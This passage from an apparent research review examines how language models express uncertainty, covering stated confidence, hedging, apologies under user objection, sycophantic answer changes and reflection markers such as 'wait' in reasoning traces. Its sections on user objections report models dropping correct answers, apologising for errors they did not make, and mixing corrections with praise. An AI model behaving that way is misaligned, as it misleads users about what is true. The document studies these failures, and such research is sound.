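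The same study also found that the six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The researchers placed an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked for the model's confidence in it. The average gap was 18 points for stated percentages, 27 points when the models chose a label from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points for the probability of the word "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 11, 22 and 8 points.

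The researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, so this attribution was no evidence that an option was correct. If the model had actually chosen an answer, its choice would have been some evidence for it, since models beat random guessing on these questions. Confidence in four incompatible options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The bias also appeared on maths problems and on open-ended versions of the MMLU questions, where calibration was again worse when the answer appeared as the model's own.

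The stated number is performed to the extent that it depends on who seems to be speaking rather than on the chance of error. It can still carry information about accuracy. If a model adds 18 points to its confidence in every answer of its own, right or wrong, its calibration suffers, but the ranking of its answers by confidence stays the same, and a user who knew about the bias could subtract it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model for its confidence, which roughly removes the bias.

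Results for newer models are patchy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to pick out the answer that a seventeen-year-old had written and to rate their confidence. Over 324 judgments, the correlation between Claude Fable 5's confidence and its correctness was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o, meaning that they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave a rating close to 88 nearly every time. The six models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88, so a rating was a better indicator of which model gave it than of whether the answer was right. Guessing an author's age is an odd task, though, and people might be no better at judging their own guesses. The same pattern may not hold for questions of fact.

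### Hedges that nobody asked for

Most people who use a chatbot never ask it for a percentage, so its unprompted hedges matter more in practice. The fullest count of these hedges comes from Sadi and colleagues, who gave five open-weight models a clear and an incomplete version of each question. Two raters labelled answers "hedged" if they used phrases such as "I think" and "might", "assertive" if they used words such as "definitely", and "qualified" if they fell in between, which included plain statements and answers with an occasional "likely".

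The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The share of wrong answers without a hedge was 75.3% overall, ranging from 61% in Gemma 4 31B to 83% in Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive, and most were plain statements that read just like correct answers.

About 44% of the answers the models attempted were wrong. The table below applies the two hedging rates to 1,000 attempted answers to show what a reader should conclude from a hedge.

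| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 109 | 62 | 171 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 334 | 495 | 829 | 40% |
| All answers | 443 | 557 | 1,000 | 44% |

A hedge gives the reader a modest warning of error, but its absence gives hardly any reassurance. The chance of error is 44% before the reader considers the wording, 64% if the answer is hedged, and 40% if it isn't. These estimates reflect the fact that 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right answers contain a hedge. The initial odds of error are 443 to 557, or about 0.80. A hedge multiplies them by 24.7/11.1, or 2.2, while its absence multiplies them by 75.3/88.9, or 0.85.

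A reader who checked all 171 hedged answers would catch 109 of the 443 errors, compared with about 76 if they checked the same number of answers at random. The hedges would therefore help this reader find errors, but checking only hedged answers would miss the other 334.

The 64% figure is specific to this set of questions. Half of the prompts were missing a piece of information needed to answer them, and some of the rest came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to trick models into wrong answers. If only 10% of a model's answers were wrong and it hedged right and wrong answers at the same rates as here, a hedged answer would have a 20% chance of being wrong, compared with 9% for an unhedged one, so it would still probably be right.

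Sadi and colleagues ran their models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and they tested no proprietary systems. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, covered a wider range, and their design allows a comparison between a model's hedging and its numerical confidence. They collected people's ratings of how confident various hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small model on those ratings to score any hedge. They asked each chatbot the same questions with no mention of uncertainty, with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and with a request for a numerical confidence rating. For some models they also measured how far repeated answers agreed in meaning. The table shows the AUROC for each measure on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions.

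| Model | Unprompted hedges | Hedges on request | Stated numbers | Agreement of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not measured |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

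Four of the six models' unprompted hedges tracked accuracy at about the level of chance. GPT-5 mini scored higher, but Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence, so a model that declines hard questions scores well even if its hedges don't track its accuracy. On two easier sets of questions, GPT-5 mini's unprompted score dropped to 0.54 and 0.57.

Instructing models to hedge helped all of them, and it helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal. Tao and colleagues take this to mean that models are aware of their uncertainty but need prompting to express it. The result does show that models can express information that their default wording leaves out. But that information may not be about the model's own state, since the instruction could equally prompt it to hedge on whatever looks obscure.

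GPT-5's percentages were fairly informative about whether its answers were correct, but its verbal hedges were almost uninformative, even when requested. Claude Sonnet 4's requested hedges were the best in the table, but its percentages were useless. This contrast is a good reason not to infer the quality of a model's hedges from the quality of its percentages, or vice versa. Both models are from 2025 and have been superseded, and their successors may behave differently.

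A model with a usable probability estimate might still hedge badly because it is poor at turning probabilities into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about topics such as floods, cancer and restaurants. The models had to describe each prediction with a phrase from a fixed list that ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They tended to choose the same phrase each time they saw the same prediction, but the phrases matched the probabilities poorly. Giving the models the probability directly, so that they didn't have to work it out from samples, did not fix this. Part of the measured mismatch is an artefact of the scoring, which penalized models for leaving phrases on the list unused, but the results still show that models can fail at converting a number into a phrase.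 Because the predictions were supplied to the models, the experiment did not test how they express uncertainty about their own answers.

In at least one setting, the model's choice of phrase indicated how likely it was to be right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) used an answer format in which the model gives its own knowledge in a separate part that begins "as far as I know". When a Qwen model wrote "I am confident" or "certainly" there, it was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for "I believe" or "likely" and 28.3% for "not sure" or "possibly". A Llama model showed the same order (70.9%, 51.2% and 30.0%). A reader could take these phrases almost at face value. But the Qwen model used none of them in 67% of its answers. It was right in 58.7% of those, close to its overall average of about 62%, so their wording gave the reader almost no information about their accuracy.

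### Comparing hedges with repeated answers

The faithfulness score that Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed in 2024 compares a model's wording with its internal confidence instead of the facts, so it doesn't penalize a model for stating an error flatly if the model had no sign that anything was wrong. They tested proprietary models on two sets of short questions. According to Tao and colleagues, the study found that the models' hedges didn't match the agreement between repeated answers, whatever the prompt.

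Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise in *MetaFaith* with 16 models and ten sets of questions, including maths, science and common-sense reasoning. A separate language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, split each answer into claims and rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. It then checked each claim against 20 further answers to the same question, as in the 2024 score, but counted an answer that was irrelevant to the claim as half a contradiction.

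The results depend on the automatic ratings of decisiveness, so Liu and colleagues tested them by inserting common hedges into 300 short answers and comparing the ratings with published human ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.67. The scoring method from the 2024 study reached only 0.21 on the same test, so that study's results rest on a much noisier measure of how hedges sound to people.

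With no instruction about uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 for faithfulness. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, and these models often did not hedge at all, even when their repeated answers disagreed widely. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. These higher averages are slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues chose the best of several instructions for each model and each set of questions after seeing the scores.

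Post-training made answer probabilities less accurate but did not do similar harm to hedging. Tülu 3 8B was tested after imitation, after preference training and after training on checked answers. Its faithfulness was 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 without instructions, and 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 with the best instructions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher after post-training than before, both with and without instructions. So post-training can leave hedges as uninformative as they were, while making a model slightly better at hedging when told to.

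The scores depend on how much the further answers agree, but Liu and colleagues generated those answers by beam search, which looks for the most probable wordings instead of drawing at random. The amount of agreement may therefore not reflect how often the model would give each answer. Agreement is also an imperfect stand-in for confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found in two models that separate attempts at a question often repeated the same mistake.

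All these scores also depend on models using hedges the way people do. A model could instead consistently write "perhaps" when its confidence is high, and a reader who learned this could still interpret the hedge. Liu and Cohan tested for such consistency by ranking each model's hedging phrases by the internal confidence behind them and checking whether the order stayed the same across sets of questions. When the ranking included "no hedge" as one of the phrases, the average rank correlation between sets was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without "no hedge", the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. These two models were mostly consistent only in the difference between hedging and not hedging, so a reader would learn little from whether the model wrote "probably" or "possibly".

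### Doubt or topic

A correlation between hedges and errors doesn't show that a model can detect which of its answers are wrong. For example, a model might answer 100 medical questions and 100 history questions, getting 50 of the medical questions and 20 of the history questions wrong. It hedges on 40% of its medical answers and 5% of its history answers, and within each topic it hedges equally often whether it is right or wrong. Overall, it hedges on 21 of its 70 wrong answers (30%) and 24 of its 130 right answers (18%). This gives an AUROC of 0.56, the same as the real models achieved, even though the hedges don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either topic.

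Topic alone probably doesn't explain the real figure. Sadi and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed each question its own baseline rate of hedging, and the odds of a hedge were still about 2.5 times higher when the answer was wrong. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each question came in two versions, and the form of the question could affect both the errors and the hedging.

The incomplete versions show how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo had led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of such prompts. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, against 39.1% for the clear versions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers, against 22.3% for the clear versions, a difference that could be chance. Hedging on right answers doubled,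 from 8.2% to 16.4%. This increase may be warranted, since a model that correctly guesses Geronimo's tribe without knowing which chief the user means has been lucky and ought to hedge. Or the models may have learned only to give vague answers to vague questions. Counting hedges can't settle which explanation is right. But only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information, as one would expect if the model had noticed the gap.

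Caveats seem to depend even more on the prompt. Elsewhere in the study, Sadi and colleagues asked 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. With no information about the user, 90.8% of the answers contained a safety caveat. When the prompt began "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", the share rose to 99.2%, although some questions, such as those about ladders or grease fires, had nothing to do with a prescription. Claims of expertise made little difference, with 94.4% for a physician and 89.6% for a pharmacology researcher. Nobody graded these answers for accuracy, so the few without a caveat may have been the most reliable. Even then, the caveats would not have helped a reader tell which of the other nine in ten answers were accurate.

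## Apologies and admissions of error when users object

Models often apologize when a user objects to an answer. Researchers study these apologies by objecting to a model's answer without giving any new evidence, then recording separately whether the model apologizes and whether it changes its claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way. In the treaty example, a user might respond to "It was 1912" with "That's completely false." The model can then apologize and switch to 1913, apologize and repeat 1912, switch without apologizing, or repeat 1912 without apologizing.

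A functional admission of error should depend on whether the answer was wrong or the objection was good. This section covers admissions that follow a user's objection. Models can also admit errors unprompted or because developers have trained them to report their own misconduct. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that three small models rarely admitted errors unprompted.

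### Experiments that counted changed answers

Earlier experiments looked only at the answer. Sharma and colleagues (2024) argued that assistants trained on human preferences are generally sycophantic, favouring agreeable answers over accurate ones, and traced this partly to biases in the preference data. If so, agreeing with the user earns something like the fixed bonus for hedging.

Laban and colleagues (2024) asked ten models "are you sure?" about their answers on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), and their accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to Alnasser and colleagues.

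The fall in accuracy shows that the changes did more harm than good, but wrong answers may still have been more likely to change than right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. After the user objects, it changes 24 of its 80 right answers (30%) and 18 of its 20 wrong ones (90%). Its accuracy drops from 80% to 74%, even though it was three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. To judge whether a model gives way more often when it is wrong, one needs both rates.

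*Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that each sycophancy benchmark uses a fixed script for the objection, so a model's score may partly reflect the script's wording.

### Apologizing without changing the claim

Alnasser and colleagues asked language models 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. They then objected to each model's answer in up to five ways, for instance by calling it false, asking for its basis or denying that the model was qualified to advise. Each objection had a mild, a medium and a strong version, for a total of 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies.

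The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. They apologized in about 33% of replies and kept the original claim in 58.7% of those, compared with 68.1% of replies without an apology. The table applies these rates to 1,000 replies and counts a softened claim as changed.

| | Claim kept | Claim changed | Total | Share changed |
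|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 192 | 135 | 327 | 41% |
| No apology | 458 | 215 | 673 | 32% |
| All replies | 650 | 350 | 1,000 | 35% |

An apology raises the chance of a changed claim from 35% to 41%. Predicting changed claims from apologies gives an AUROC of about 0.55, and most changes came without an apology. A language model did the labelling, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 97% of apologies but only 71% of claim outcomes, mostly because softened claims are hard to tell from kept ones. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 69% of claim outcomes.

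Users can see whether a reply repeats the original date without relying on the apology, but the apology may contradict the rest of the reply. One model had correctly dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989. When the user objected, it agreed that the user was right, gave 1989 again, and apologized "for the error", though it had made none. Another model apologized "if there was a misunderstanding" and correctly repeated that oxygen has atomic number 8. This reply admits no error, but the study counts both as apologies that kept the claim. The 58.7% is therefore an upper limit on the share of apologies that admitted an error but left the claim unchanged.

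Apologies also became more common as the objections grew harsher, from 22.5% for mild ones to 33.1% for medium and 42.4% for strong. "That's completely false" contains no more evidence than "I don't think that's quite right". A blunt user is probably surer of the facts, but if the models were taking that into account, they should also have revised more, and Alnasser and colleagues report no corresponding rise in revision. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five multimodal models, likewise found that giving way depended more on the form of the pressure than on its strength.

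The 14 models differed widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%, and the differences did not follow capability. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 apologized, they kept the claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B more often changed the claim when they apologized, but this may not mean their apologies were more meaningful. They kept their claims in only about 34% to 41% of all replies, so even apologies placed at random would mostly have accompanied a changed claim.

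GPT-5.2's low figure does not show that it weighed the objections well either, since a model that ignored every objection would score even lower. GPT-5.2 did respond when the user warned that its advice could do harm, keeping its claim intact 24.5 points less often than usual. It presumably softened the advice in these cases, since it almost never dropped a claim. It also helped write the questions, which may have favoured it.

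### Whether the first answer was wrong

Alnasser and colleagues scored the first answers only on the fact questions. Two language models judged about 96% of these answers correct, and a manual check of 50 was consistent with this. So nearly every apology that admitted an error on these questions was for a correct answer.

Besides the false-alarm rate, we need to know how often the models apologize when they are wrong. If they do so far more often than when they are right, their apologies are evidence of error. By the audit's figures, about 350 of the replies to fact questions followed a wrong first answer, but the study doesn't report apologies separately for them. Fact questions also make up only 630 of the 2,310 scenarios. For the explanations and advice, we can't tell whether a model was right to keep or drop its claim. The study shows that models often apologize without revising, but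 it can't show whether they are more likely to do either when they are wrong.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied whether a model's first answer was right in a small experiment. They asked the model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right. They then showed it its answer, sometimes with advice from another model, and asked for a final choice. In some trials, they had secretly swapped the answer for the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct ones 8.8% of the time. The question takes almost no effort to check, and the experiment didn't record apologies.

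### Referring the user to a professional

When a user objects, some replies defer to an outside expert or source, often by telling the user to consult a doctor or a lawyer. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, the share of replies that did this was 57.3% for health advice, 49.4% for legal advice and 32.7% for financial advice, but 5.7% for facts and 3.0% for explanations.

These referrals seem to depend on whether an obvious professional exists. Across all three kinds of question, models referred users to another authority in about 30% of health replies and 29% of law replies, but in only 14% to 15% of replies about politics and religion. The stakes can be just as high in those two areas, but there is no obvious profession to refer people to. A referral can still be useful when it doesn't reflect doubt. For example, a doctor can examine the patient, which the model can't do however good its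 first answer was.

Two replies to a user with frequent migraines show how much referrals can differ. Both models had first suggested common painkillers. When the user objected, one model explained that three or four migraines a week are a warning sign and need a professional evaluation. That reason is relevant to the user's case, but the model could have given it in its first reply. The other model apologized "for the confusion" and claimed that it was not authorized to give medical advice, although it had just given some. Nothing in the objection concerned the migraines themselves, but because nobody scored the original advice, we can't say whether either model was right to withdraw it.

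### Giving way because the answer was uncertain

A model may give way out of sycophancy, or because it is unsure, just as a person unsure of a date may sensibly defer to someone who objects. Suppose the model is 60% sure that an event happened in 1912, and users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The odds that 1912 is right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The objection multiplies them by 20/80, giving 0.375, or a probability of 27%, so the model should now doubt its answer. If it had been 95% sure, the same objection would have left it 83% sure, and it should have kept its answer.

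In a typical experiment, the objection follows every answer, right or wrong, so it gives no information about whether the answer is correct, and the best response is to ignore it. Nothing in the model's input indicates this. Conceding may therefore be a reasonable habit applied in an artificial setting, provided that the model concedes mainly when its confidence is low.

Kumaran and colleagues tested this directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence from its calibrated answer probabilities. They then told Gemma which latitude a second model had chosen and how often that model was supposedly right. The second model was invented, so the researchers could make it agree or disagree with Gemma. They showed Gemma its first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

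Gemma changed its answer more often when it had been less confident and when the adviser was said to be more accurate. Both patterns make sense, but the size of the effect differs from what an ideal reasoner would show. With two options, such a reasoner should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its first answer was hidden.

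| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma mostly switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance, yet Gemma usually followed the advice unless it was at least 77% confident in its own answer. On average, opposing advice shifted Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice shifted it by about the right amount.

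Gemma was less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer. When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own. Ordinary chats resemble the condition with the answer shown, because the model's earlier reply stays in the conversation.

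Kumaran and colleagues conclude that simple sycophancy doesn't explain these results. They argue that a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, and that seeing its own answer shouldn't make it less likely to change that answer. The first point is weaker than the second, because becoming surer when people already agree does little to please them. A model that has learned to please people might therefore overreact mainly to disagreement. The adviser here was also another model with a stated accuracy, and a model may defer to such an adviser differently than to an annoyed user.

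A test closer to ordinary disagreement comes from Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They put multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business to seven models, repeating each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4). They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of repeats that chose each option. If all the repeats agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two options, it is 1 bit. The researchers then proposed a new option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between it and its original answer. The table shows how often models switched.

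| Questions | Seven-model average, H = 0 | Seven-model average, H > 0 | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty clearly affects how often models switch answers. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the questions it answered consistently and 77.2% of the others. A few combinations of model and subject showed no such difference, including OLMo 3.1 32B on business.

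Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and argue that the usual tests overstate it by including uncertain questions. Leaving out those questions lowers the average switch rate by only 2 to 3 points, because models answered most questions consistently. Uncertainty makes a model more likely to switch, but most switches in this experiment happened when the model had shown no uncertainty.

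"Pure sycophancy" also overstates what remains. A model that always picks the same one of four options might still honestly prefer a fifth. When Guo and colleagues proposed the wrong option that the model had chosen most often, switching rose even at zero entropy. In the main test they picked the wrong option at random, so such a preference can explain only part of the baseline. No switch could correct an error, even when the model's consistent answer was wrong, because the new option was always wrong too.

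### Corrections that readers miss

If a model apologizes and then repeats the right date, its claim hasn't changed, but the user may think it has. Alnasser and colleagues warn of this but don't test it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined a related problem in which the user makes the false claim, such as when a student asks for study resources on a statement that happens to be wrong.

Across five languages, seven models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies. They mixed the correction with praise or agreement in 29.4% of all replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its replies. The replies averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback.

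The researchers then asked 300 people to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading such replies. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit correction with no praise or agreement reliably lowered the ratings. Even after such a correction, participants rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time (46.7% in English, 43.8% in German), compared with about 29% after indirect pushback in both languages. Chinese speakers reliably changed their ratings only after replies with agreement followed by indirect pushback. This result for Chinese speakers needs repeating because the groups were small, with 300 people spread over three languages and four kinds of reply.

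Participants saw praise and agreement, not apologies, so the comparison is indirect. But if readers can miss a correction when it comes with a compliment, they could plausibly think "You're right, I apologize" retracts the correct date, even though the response states that date right afterward.

### Repair or revision

Apologies follow the tone of the user's objection while the claim mostly stays the same, which is the best case for reading them as social repair, an effort to smooth things over with the user. Their wording often fits this reading. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) quotes a chatbot that apologises for any lack of clarity and promises to do its best, which it could say after any error or none. Such apologies may influence users. In the student conversations analysed in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest positive predictor that the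 student would stay engaged, while visibly wrong answers predicted the reverse. But some of those apologies came with a correction, such as a mean of 12.167 in place of 11, and the students may have been responding to the correction.

Real revision is clearest when the model can check the claim, as in the even-number task. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that models tend to keep their answers when they can verify what the user says and to follow the user when checking takes a lot of effort. Two models stopped conceding on hard puzzles when set to reason as long as possible. However, models can give in even on problems they are able to solve. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test on engineering problems, a student presented correct work and claimed that it was wrong. Three open-weight models rejected the work on 34.6% of the problems they had solved themselves.

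A model that switches its answer more often on uncertain questions might be deferring because the user could know better, or it might have learned to please users and resist them only when its own answer is strong. Changing how reliable the user seems can help separate these explanations. Gemma did respond to its adviser's stated accuracy, but it also followed a coin toss. Guo and colleagues found that models switched more when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Deferring to a physician is reasonable for a model that is unsure of a diagnosis. But the appeal to experts also made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B switch more on questions they had answered the same way every time, which is harder to defend unless those answers were wrong.

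## Whether "let me reconsider" changes the answer

Models also express doubt about their answers when no user has objected. Suppose a reasoning model adds up an invoice and gets £412. It writes "Wait, let me check that", adds the items again in a different order, gets £421 and corrects the total. The word "wait" is a reconsideration marker, adding the items again is a check, and replacing £412 with £421 is a change of answer.

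A model can announce a reconsideration, recheck its work or change its answer without doing the other two. It could write "Wait, is that right? Yes, £412" without adding anything up. It could also add the items a second time without announcing it, and get £412 again. Most experiments on reasoning traces measure one of the three, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

### How often a second look changes the answer

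In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They had a language model mark every line that stated a possible answer. They counted everything between one stated answer and the next as a reflection, whether or not it contained a word like "wait".

More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens (words or word fragments) but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

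These figures understate the value of reflection because most first answers were already right and left nothing to correct. Qwen3-8B solved 92.2% of the 500 problems in Math500 with its first answer and 97.4% with its last, so its wrong answers fell from 39 to 13. It stated about seven answers per problem, which makes nearly 3,000 reflections for a net gain of 26 problems. Fewer than 1% of the reflections helped, but they removed two thirds of the errors.

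The true gain from reconsidering may be smaller, because human judges rejected about 6% of the extracted answers, and an intermediate value mistaken for a first answer would look like an error the model later fixed. Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a stated answer in its trace. On Math500, this halved the length of the traces and lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4%. Across all five sets, it used 30% fewer tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model too early, which would exaggerate the loss.

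Kang and colleagues report that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they reflected because they were unsure. DeepSeek-R1 stated 6.3 answers per problem on Math500, the easiest set, and 3.7 on AIME 2024, a much harder American contest. Six of the eight models showed this pattern. However, all eight wrote less after their first answer on Math500 than on AIME 2024, with R1 averaging 2,194 tokens and 3,450 tokens respectively. The models repeated themselves more often on easy problems, but each repetition was short.

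Training seems to improve the first answer much more than the ability to correct it. Kang and colleagues compared two maths models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They also trained two other models to imitate example traces, varying the share that contained a successful self-correction from none to all. The share had no consistent effect on how often the models fixed their own errors, so a model can evidently pick up the habit of reflecting without getting better at correcting itself.

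*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a task that, unlike a maths problem, has many acceptable answers, but with strict rules. Eight models were asked to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. The models could not reuse puzzles from the test. Three language models judged each attempt, and any one of them could reject it. After a rejection, the model being tested explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again.

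Of the retries that failed, 85% failed in the same way as before. For example, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, with the false justification that it was not part of the test. On the next attempt it chose the same riddle with the same justification.

The 85% figure excludes the successful retries, which raised the share of valid questions from 23% to 44%. Most failures also fell into a few categories, so about 75% of the failed retries would have matched the original failure's category by chance. A plain retry, in which the model replaced the rejected question without advice, is a more useful comparison. It worked about as well as retrying with a list of keywords or a set of instructions. Retrying with a written explanation of the failure worked better on average, but not reliably within individual models.

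Much of the improvement could therefore have come from trying again. Whether an answer changes doesn't show whether reflection worked. These models also reflected on request, after learning that their work had failed, so the result may not apply when a model writes "wait" unprompted.

### What happens without the words

Researchers can test whether the markers matter by preventing a model from writing them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, using a method they call NoWait. At each step, the method makes words such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "check" almost impossible for the model to generate.

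Across three models and three maths contests, the reasoning traces became 13% to 31% shorter. Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, never by more than 3 points. The reasoning itself still mattered a lot. When a prompt made Qwen3-32B skip most of its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 81% to 25%.

The models could do without markers such as "let me reconsider" because they kept checking their work. In one trace without markers, Qwen3-32B rejected a false root and then tested its solution in both of the original equations. When the markers were available, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times.

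Wang and colleagues found, however, that three smaller Qwen3 models lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-32B's score stayed roughly the same. The smaller models were distilled, meaning they had learned to reason by imitating another model's traces, whereas Qwen3-32B had learned through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they imitated, including its markers. If so, writing the word sets off a check in these models. But the distilled models also had far fewer parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

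Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied two distilled DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They either prompted the model to avoid reflection markers or masked the markers so that the model could not write them. As controls, they did the same with random words and with words about as frequent as the markers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt on AIME 2024 and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

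| Condition | AIME, 1.5B | AIME, 7B | GSM8K, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 15.1 | 21.6 | 78.6 | 91.2 |
| Prompt against markers | 6.7 | 23.3 | 78.2 | 87.7 |
| Markers masked | 10.1 | 23.4 | 75.6 | 89.5 |
| Random words masked | 7.3 | 20.1 | 74.6 | 88.8 |
| Equally frequent words masked | 10.0 | 20.5 | 74.4 | 88.4 |

On AIME, masking the markers helped the larger model slightly and hurt the smaller one. Neither difference is large, since each of the contest's 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points. The gain was clearer when the 7B model had 16 attempts at each problem. It solved 58.8% of the problems at least once with the markers masked, compared with 48.1% without masking.

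The limit on response length may also explain the 7B result. Yu and colleagues cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, but in Kang and colleagues' data the same model averaged 7,259 tokens before its first answer to an AIME 2024 problem. It solved 52.1% of those problems in Kang and colleagues' data, compared with 21.6% in Yu and colleagues' test. Many of its attempts under the limit must have ended before it reached an answer. If masking made the traces shorter, more of them would finish in time, and accuracy could rise even if the markers were useful. On GSM8K, where problems need much less working, masking lowered both models' scores by 2 to 3 points.

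In every column, masking random ordinary words was at least as harmful as masking the markers, although Yu and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to the markers. However, the random words included "first", "value", "total" and "result", which are hard to avoid in a maths solution. Besides "wait" and "hmm", the list of markers contains "I", "we", "let", "using" and "consider", so masking it disrupts much more than reconsideration.

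The most informative result is that, on GSM8K, the 7B model almost never stopped checking its work when it could not write the markers. Yu and colleagues measured this by having a language model judge which responses contained any verification. In one response written without the markers, the model noted "a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350.

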